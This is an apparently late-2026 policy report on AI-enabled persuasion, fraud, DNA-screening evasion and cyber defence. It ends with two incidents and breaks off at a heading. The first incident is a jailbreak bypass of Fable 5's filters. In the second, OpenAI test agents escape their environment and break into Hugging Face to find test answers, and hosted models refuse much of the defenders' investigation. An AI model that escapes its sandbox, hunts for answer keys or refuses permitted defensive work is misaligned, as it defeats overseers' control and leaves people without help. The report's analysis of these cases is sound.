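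The evidence on labels is thinner. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that did not find that labelling a message as AI-generated made it less persuasive. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. Both findings can hold because readers may not mind that a machine wrote something but may become wary if they learn it is meant to change their minds. A platform can at best infer machine authorship from the text. To disclose intent, it would need to know who runs the account and why, which a hostile operator will not reveal.

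The experiments probably overstate what a foreign campaign could achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had chosen to join a paid study, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A foreign operator would have to find people willing to talk for that long, and would usually need accounts on someone else's platform to reach them. Platforms can require a telephone number, look for accounts run by the same operator and limit how many strangers one account may contact. These checks work equally well whether the messages are true or false, and whether a person or an AI wrote them. They do not apply when people choose to ask a foreign chatbot about politics.

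### Fraud leaves a trail of money

Besides a message's wording, a mail service can check whether the sending domain signed the message, how old that domain is, where the links lead, and whether thousands of other people received something similar. A language model can rewrite the text for each recipient at almost no cost, but the sender still needs a domain with a good reputation or access to someone's real account. Mail providers can strengthen these checks by requiring senders to authenticate their mail. Google began requiring this of bulk senders in February 2024 and later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages.

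Google also claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Most of what it blocks must be crude bulk mail, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the filter handles a well-researched message to one finance director. Such messages are now easy to produce. In a 2024 trial with 101 participants, Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked a link in personalised emails that AI had written and sent automatically. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while 12% clicked a link in a generic message.

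If the message gets through, the fraudster usually still needs a payment. The bank can compare the amount, recipient, device and time of day with years of the customer's ordinary behaviour. The fraudster also needs an account to receive the money, and opening one normally involves identity checks. Better-written messages don't remove these obstacles. According to the trade body UK Finance, British banks stopped £1.45 billion of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2024, or about 67 pence in every pound attempted, and lost £722 million. The share slightly overstates the banks' success, because they decide what counts as an attempt and may count a criminal who tries the same card several times more than once. Governments can use similar methods for the payments they make. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in its 2024 financial year.

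Banks are worse at catching fraud when the fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment. The password, device and location are then all genuine, and the recipient may be the only sign of fraud. British customers lost about £450 million this way in 2024. Since October of that year, British rules have required the sending and receiving banks to split the cost of reimbursing most victims. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals have opened or borrowed.

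A 2024 fraud against the engineering company Arup shows why payment checks can be a better defence than detecting fake video. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which the other participants, including the finance director, were fakes, and then made 15 transfers worth about $25 million to five local bank accounts. A video detector would have had to work live, on a compressed call, against a generator it might not have been trained on. A rule requiring staff to confirm large payments to new recipients by phoning a known number would have worked even if nobody noticed that the video was fake. Criminals adapt to payment controls, for example by moving to cryptocurrency or to banks in countries with weaker checks, but this is harder than rewriting an email.

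### How suppliers screen DNA

A DNA supplier that screens its orders checks them against a database for dangerous pathogens and toxins, as Nouri describes. It also checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. The supplier can then fill, delay or refuse the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. A person can spend several days investigating a doubtful order, which is impossible for a filter on a chatbot or social platform.

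Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so AI could be used to evade it. Proteins with different sequences can sometimes fold into similar shapes and function similarly. A team led by Microsoft scientists used openly available design software to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, then tested whether screening tools would recognise the genes for them. The team started with the toxin ricin, and The Tech (2025) reports that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences in that early trial passed screening at four DNA companies.

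The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), tested four screening tools and found that they could not reliably detect the altered sequences. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked with the tools' makers for ten months on repairs, which reached suppliers around the world before publication. After the repairs, the tools caught on average about 97% of the altered sequences that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function.

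The researchers did all of this by computer simulation, so nobody knows how many of the missed sequences would have worked. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins and suggested that the design software may not be good enough to make something that escapes the repaired tools and still functions. That is reassuring about the software of 2025, but later software may soon be good enough.

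In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the four repaired tools a harder test, using short pieces of the altered sequences. Two tools did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both improved. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening tools or sell DNA, so independent tests would be welcome. The team does acknowledge that the existing tools will fail if design software becomes able to produce working proteins that barely resemble known ones.

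*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) therefore proposes screening sequences by what they do, beginning with toxins, the easiest case. It argues that this is feasible because a protein must obey physical and chemical constraints to work, and software can learn these. Wittmann and colleagues report that nobody has such a system ready for use, and they doubt that a short sequence alone would always contain enough information. The supplier may also have to consider a customer's other orders and credentials.

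Failures in checking customers may be more urgent than failures in the software. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered material related to a dangerous virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. Obtaining the material did not require AI. The consortium's members had promised to screen, but this evidently did not ensure that they checked carefully.

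### Who has to screen

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without announcing it. Legal requirements to screen are even rarer.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Suppliers with a duty to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Those that sell to federally funded life scientists |
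| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | None yet under EU law; the act would cover all sellers and makers |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from 2024 | None; the guidance is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, stalled over other provisions | None yet |
| China | No national guidance | None; some large suppliers follow the industry consortium's rules |

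The table's entries for countries outside the United States draw on Mehta and Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Euronews (2026) confirmed in June that no European law covered these purchases. The American policy came later. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the screening systems by attacking them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

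The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. Machines already in use are exempt, and manufacturers are only encouraged to buy them back, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which draws on an article in *Science*. NIST has to do much of the work quickly and without assured funding.

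Private laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A malicious buyer could also pose as a private customer. Suppliers with federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, but suppliers with only private customers save money by not screening. Major American suppliers have therefore asked for a law that also covers their competitors. In The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, a DNA supplier argues that such a law would also need audits and penalties. Bills were pending in both houses of Congress in November.

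An American law requiring DNA screening would reach well beyond the United States. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them, so the law might cover roughly half of global orders. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of suppliers are in China and recommends putting screening on the agenda of the American talks with Beijing. Unlike a limit on AI models, a screening law would place very little burden on AI developers.

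### What the adversary cannot cheaply change

The three fields differ most in how much an adversary must give up to avoid detection.

| What the defender screens | Main signal | What it costs to change the signal | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media and text | Traces in the file or wording | Little: edit it or use another generator | Platforms, often after people have seen it |
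| Phishing and fraud | Sender's record, payment history, receiving account | Wording costs almost nothing; trusted domains and bank accounts cost more | Mail services and banks |
| DNA orders | Sequence and customer's identity | A heavily altered protein may stop working; a false identity may be easy | DNA suppliers, where they screen |

A forger can change a video's fine detail without making it less convincing, because viewers do not rely on that detail to believe what they see. An attacker has less freedom to alter a toxin's sequence, because changing it too much destroys the function he wants. Payment fraud falls somewhere in between, since the attacker can imitate a customer's habits but still needs the money to reach an account he controls.

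Reliable warning signs protect the country only if the companies that can detect them have to act on them. Banks are licensed, keep records and bear some of the losses from fraud, and few ordinary payments bypass them. DNA suppliers have warning signs that are at least as reliable, but most have no legal duty to use them. A country with limited money would probably gain more from legally requiring its remaining DNA suppliers to screen orders and making banks share the cost of fraud than from buying a better deepfake detector. To counter propaganda, it would do better to digitally sign its own statements and press platforms to investigate networks of accounts, while accepting that some arguments that are true and openly AI-made will still persuade people.

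## Domestic models for cyber defence

An intruder helped by a foreign model must eventually act on a machine that somebody in the defending country owns. The owner can repair its software in advance, watch it for odd behaviour and examine the damage afterwards, without cooperation from the model's operator. Counter-models also have their longest record in cyber defence. Since the 1980s, researchers have built software that learns a network's normal activity and flags departures from it, and the Pentagon's DARPA held its first contest for fully automatic defence systems between 2014 and 2016.

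### Repairing flaws, spotting intruders and reconstructing attacks

The most lasting thing a counter-model can do is find and help repair software flaws before attackers use them. The traditional automatic method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. A language model can also read the code, suggest where a mistake might be, and write an input that should trigger it. If the program misbehaves, the flaw is real. The model then drafts a patch, and the system rebuilds the program, retries the input and runs the project's usual tests to check that nothing else has broken.

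A model looks for intrusions by searching records of logins, file access and network connections for known attacks and unusual activity, much as Nouri proposes. A large organisation gets more alerts than its staff can read, so a language model can help by gathering context for each one and ranking the alerts. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy from a Washington think tank, also lists recognising malware and automatically blocking some attacks as uses of AI. It cautions that the strongest results so far come from controlled or pilot settings. An attacker may also target the defensive model by planting text in the data it reads, to make the model reveal information or act against its owner.

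After an intrusion, investigators have to work out how the attacker got in, which accounts he used, what he copied and whether he left a way back in. A model can put millions of log entries in order and draft a timeline much faster than a person can. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its response to a 2026 break-in. People still have to check the timeline, because the model may miss a step that would let the attacker return.

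A patch protects everybody who installs it against every attacker who would have used that flaw. A detector has to catch each attack separately, and reconstructing an attack helps only after some of the harm has happened. This is a good reason to put repair first, and the public evidence for repair is also much stronger.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs, mostly modelled on past flaws. A patch earned up to six points and demonstrating a flaw earned up to two, with a penalty for too many wrong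 answers.

Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 68% of all the planted flaws, compared with 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

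DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that somebody patched. Its figure of about $152 per task is much lower because it counts any successful submission as a task, including a demonstration with no patch, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. A single team would have spent less in total, since six others would not have been duplicating its search, but it would also have missed some flaws.

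About half of the planted flaws were fairly easy. Under ideal conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing, and a general-purpose coding agent could patch 33 when they gave it an input that triggered each flaw. The teams' systems found 22 that fuzzing alone had not, which the researchers credit mainly to language models' understanding of code. But the systems also missed some easy flaws for mundane reasons, such as running out of disk space, and the second- and third-placed teams' systems stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied the basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. A small water company, which has nobody to restart a crashed system, would probably benefit more from reliability than from a more capable model.

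Checking patches took far more human effort than writing them. Zhang and colleagues paid about $340 for two coding agents to write patches for the planted flaws, then spent two person-weeks reviewing the results by hand. Some patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong.

The finalists then moved on to real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, using tools that anyone can download. They had less success with the companies that run essential services. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some operators thought their own staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. The most successful exception was a medical device project in which Trail of Bits, the runner-up, worked with the US health department and fixed many flaws.

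### Early access for defenders in 2026

In 2026, two American companies gave selected defenders stronger models than the public could use. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners, who maintain much of the software that the internet and other infrastructure depend on. Anthropic gave them Claude Mythos Preview, which it had held back from general release because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse.

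Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A partner bank also used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

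OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, verified defenders could get a version with fewer restrictions through what OpenAI calls Trusted Access for Cyber, and a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was available for authorised attack testing. Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026) reports that in August the company added a higher tier for its partners with a more advanced model.

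Under trusted access, admitting only 50 large organisations makes misuse less likely but leaves out most of those that need help, while admitting thousands makes it more likely that one of them is careless or dishonest. OpenAI partly solves this by letting security companies build its models into their products. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* explains that these companies' customers benefit from the model without direct access to it. A school district could therefore get some protection through a supplier it already pays.

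### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
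| Candidates the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figure for candidates covers only Mythos Preview, while the November figure includes other Claude models. Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Between those months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three, so the backlog of unpatched flaws roughly tripled even though the share patched doubled.

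The main limit is the number of people available to check, report and fix flaws. Outside security firms check many of the candidates before anyone contacts a maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% as real, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because there are too few people to handle them. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In March, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, paused one for open-source software because flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed.

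Some outsiders doubt the figures themselves. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity has a commercial interest because he works for a company that sells information about flaws, but these are simple comparisons of Anthropic's own data. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. Anthropic replies in effect that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. That policy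 is reasonable, but outsiders must rely on the company's word in the meantime.

Repair goes faster when the organisation that scans the code also owns it. In three weeks, businesses used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scanning tool had covered 30,000 codebases since March and that more than 500,000 findings had been "automatically determined to be fixed". The two counts are not a fair comparison of the companies, because an automatic system judged OpenAI's findings to be fixed and a finding may be much less serious than the flaws in Anthropic's count.

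None of these counts measures how many systems have installed the patches. Anthropic points out that a released patch may not be widely installed, and a patch does not protect a hospital that has not installed it.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Defenders have some advantages. A company can see its own source code, which an outsider often can't, and scan each change before release. It can also use several models and hold back a product until the serious flaws are gone. CSIS argues that AI could transform American cyber defence, mainly by letting defenders find flaws, notice attacks and repair damage much faster than people can alone. This depends on trusted access to strong models, quick decisions about which flaws matter most, and an effective process for fixing them. CSIS therefore wants the government to act as a clearinghouse, use its purchasing power to demand secure software,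 and fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

CSIS is less optimistic about the near future. It expects organisations to be severely vulnerable until they have fully installed AI defences, and sees a significant risk that attackers will move faster in the meantime. It thinks that without government incentives, good practice will spread slowly to power plants and water companies, which often lack money and expertise and run old control systems that need custom repairs.

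Rescorla thinks the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. He argues that defenders will often be unable to scan and patch existing code soon enough, because attackers have similar tools and will find the same flaws. He accepts that the number of flaws may be finite, as a Mozilla engineer has argued, so defenders might eventually remove them. But he does not regard Firefox as evidence about the near term, since Mozilla had early access to Mythos.

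An older argument holds that attackers have an advantage regardless of whose model is better. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that using an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. An attacker may need only one flaw in one neglected machine, while the defender has to persuade programmers, suppliers and thousands of operators to help with the defence.

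How much an attacker gains from needing only one flaw depends on whether his model finds flaws that the defender's model missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital system has 100 flaws and the defender finds and repairs 95. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the other five, he has a 41% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.9⁵ is about 0.41. But flaws that one good model missed may also be hard for a similar model to find. If his chance of finding each flaw is only 1%, his chance of finding at least one falls to about 5%. Overlap between what the two models find therefore helps the defender only after he has installed the patches. Until then, the attacker can exploit the flaws that both models found.

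There is some evidence that separate teams sometimes find the same flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how researchers at the company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The security company Wiz found the same flaw independently, so an attacker could presumably have found it too. Defenders had two months to prepare protections with PHP's maintainers before the public learned of the flaw in October 2026.

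Rescorla suggests rewriting old code in safer languages, which could remove whole classes of flaws without anyone finding them one by one. He cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, whose developers used an Anthropic model to move it to the language Rust in under two weeks. But he doubts that engineers can properly review so much new code, and considers it an open question whether large rewrites will make software more secure.

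The evidence seems to support Rescorla for old software that many small organisations run, and CSIS for software whose maker can scan it and update it remotely. A browser company can get a patch to most of its users within days, while a hospital may have to test one on equipment that cannot be switched off, with few people to do the work. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University similarly argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the real challenge is confirming that patches work and installing them without breaking anything.

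### What a head start buys

A defender with a better model than the attacker's can find flaws that the attacker cannot yet find. If an open model will reach the same ability after a lag of *L* days, the spare time for a given flaw is

*S* = *L* − (*F* + *P* + *I*),

where *F* is the time to find and confirm the flaw, *P* the time to write a patch, and *I* the time to test and install it. A negative *S* means that attackers get a capable model before the machine is safe.

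This example assumes a lag of four months, or about 120 days, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for open models, and 30 days to find and confirm a flaw. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average is probably optimistic, because it presumably leaves out the many flaws that maintainers have not patched. In the first case, a browser updates itself within 14 days of a patch. In the second, a hospital takes 120 days to test the patch and wait for a maintenance period. In the third, the hospital's software supplier also leaves the flaw report in a queue for 60 days.

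| Invented case | Days until the repair is installed | With a 120-day lag | With a 210-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 58 | 62 days to spare | 152 days to spare |
| Hospital | 164 | 44 days late | 46 days to spare |
| Hospital whose supplier has a backlog | 224 | 104 days late | 14 days late |

The longer lag, seven months, is the top of UK AISI's four-to-seven-month range for cyber tasks. It would protect the hospital in the second case but not the one in the third. A faster scanner would not help either hospital much. Even if it cut the time for finding and confirming a flaw from 30 days to one, both would still be late under the shorter lag. Cutting installation from 120 days to 60 would protect the hospital without a backlog, with 16 days to spare.

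The table overstates the defender's advantage, because publishing a patch can reveal the flaw. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, even without the best model. The Hacker News quotes the security researcher Himanshu Anand as saying that AI can turn such a comparison into a working attack in 30 minutes. That is one researcher's claim and surely does not hold for every flaw. If it held for this one, the hospital in the second case would be exposed from day 44, when the patch came out, until day 164. The head start protects a machine only until the patch is public. After that, the machine's safety depends on how fast its owner installs the patch.

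Under the usual disclosure rules, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so that users can update. For open-source software, though, the patch itself is public from the start. The hospital that needs 120 days to update would also still be unpatched long after the 45 days had passed.

The lag is also uncertain. Ji and Lohn note that early research suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might match the latest American models in cyber security. If so, attackers had a comparable model by June, about two months after Glasswing began. A hostile state also doesn't have to wait for an open release. CSIS says most assessments expect China to have such abilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already.

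Each new generation of models may find flaws that the last one missed, which restarts the race to patch. If generations arrived every four months and a hospital always took 164 days to finish its repairs, it would never catch up. For slow operators, spending on spare equipment for testing patches, or on barriers between old machines and the internet, might do more good than another scan. Anthropic recommends measures such as stronger login checks and good logs, because they improve security without depending on any one patch arriving in time.

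### Countries without a frontier model

Most countries cannot build a frontier model, so they have to rent one or adapt an open one. Renting gives them a stronger model. ITPro reports that OpenAI was working on cyber testing and standards with government bodies in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the European Union and Britain. In September OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support, to be used over six months. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) describes the initiative as global and aimed first at defenders with few resources. Defenders would still have to keep installing patches after the six months ended.

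A country that rents a model gets its head start only once the provider grants access. If the lag is 120 days and a ministry waits 60 for approval, it loses half of its head start. OpenAI decides who gets its most capable cyber model, although CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that it does not want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. The provider's government can also intervene. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and later revoked them, which showed other countries that they could lose access at short notice. A renting country may also have to send source code, or details of its unrepaired flaws, to a foreign company.

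An open model avoids these problems because the country can run it on its own computers and keep its logs and code at home. The country can also combine the model with the free tools from DARPA's challenge. But attackers can download the same model on the same day, so the country gets no head start. It still has a defender's other advantages, such as access to its own code and the right to scan it openly. The country would also have to trust the foreign developer not to have hidden a weakness in the model. It could limit that risk by having people review every patch and not letting the model install anything.

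It might make sense to rent a strong model for occasional deep scans of the most important systems and use an open one for daily monitoring, where sensitive data accumulates and a sudden loss of service would do the most damage. Renting could be safer if members of the coalition that Zelikow and colleagues propose guaranteed each other access.

Countries without a strong model still benefit from software fixes made elsewhere. When an American scan leads to a patch for Linux, a clinic in Kenya can install it for free. But nobody abroad is likely to scan Kenya's national health database or the local power company's custom control software. A country with a small budget should therefore scan the software that only it uses, and spend most of the rest of its budget on installing patches from abroad quickly.

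## Two incidents of 2026: a bypassed filter and a blocked defender

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how filters on hosted models perform outside planned tests. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after researchers reported a way past its safeguards. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model hub Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff asked hosted models to help investigate, the models refused much of the work.

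### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public, so it had stronger filters. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these filters include a "safety margin", meaning they deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

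Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower bypass and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive also told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June.

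The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official saying that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, whose wording Bloomberg (2026) published, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law can treat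 giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans, including defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software.

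The government may not have had the legal power to issue the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users of a hosted model receive answers, not the weights, and that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

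### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic says the bypass was minor. It got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests on the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On this account, the bypass reached only into the safety margin. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report's contents.

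The administration considered the bypass serious. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), presidential adviser David Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the barrier between the public model and the cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, the government then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought Anthropic could hardly call the bypass trivial, because it had itself argued that Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

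Officials also had concerns beyond the bypass. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes one in its headline. The White House also reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Fortune (2026) noted that the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon.

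The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced. The account is specific enough for others to test, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But the comparison does not fully address Sacks's concern, because a small breach can indicate that larger ones are possible, and checking this one's output could not rule that out.

Part of the problem was that the two sides had no shared scale. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

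- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on the others, since the company's officials had described the bypass as relatively simple. The first criterion compares a jailbreak with whatever is already available, so each poorly guarded model that reaches the market makes the next jailbreak look less serious, even if attackers can do just as much harm with it.

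### The repair

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

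He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, saying that the department had re-evaluated the risk of diversion, Fox Business reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Public access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

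Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this one known technique. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The service passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

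Because Anthropic controlled the service, everyone who used Fable 5 from 1 July got the new filter. The company could also loosen a filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August cut the number of biology questions Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing.

The 19 days are a poor measure of how long a repair takes, because they include negotiations and a staged return. Fox Business noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Training the classifier may have taken only a few of those days.

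While Fable 5 was offline, attackers could still use other models, including GLM-5.2, which no government could suspend. Z.ai released it within days of the order, and by 25 June hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

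In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, could carry out cyber attacks. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers that guard its public service in order to measure their full capability. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

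Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion from several warnings taken together. The company uses language models to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security records, which is roughly the kind of defence Nouri recommends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

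However, Hugging Face's staff seem to have responded to the first warnings more slowly than they could have. The agents moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach a member of staff within minutes on any day.

OpenAI controlled the agents and was in a better position to stop them, but such control is of little use unless the operator monitors the model closely. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, although Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack by then. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

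### Why the hosted models refused

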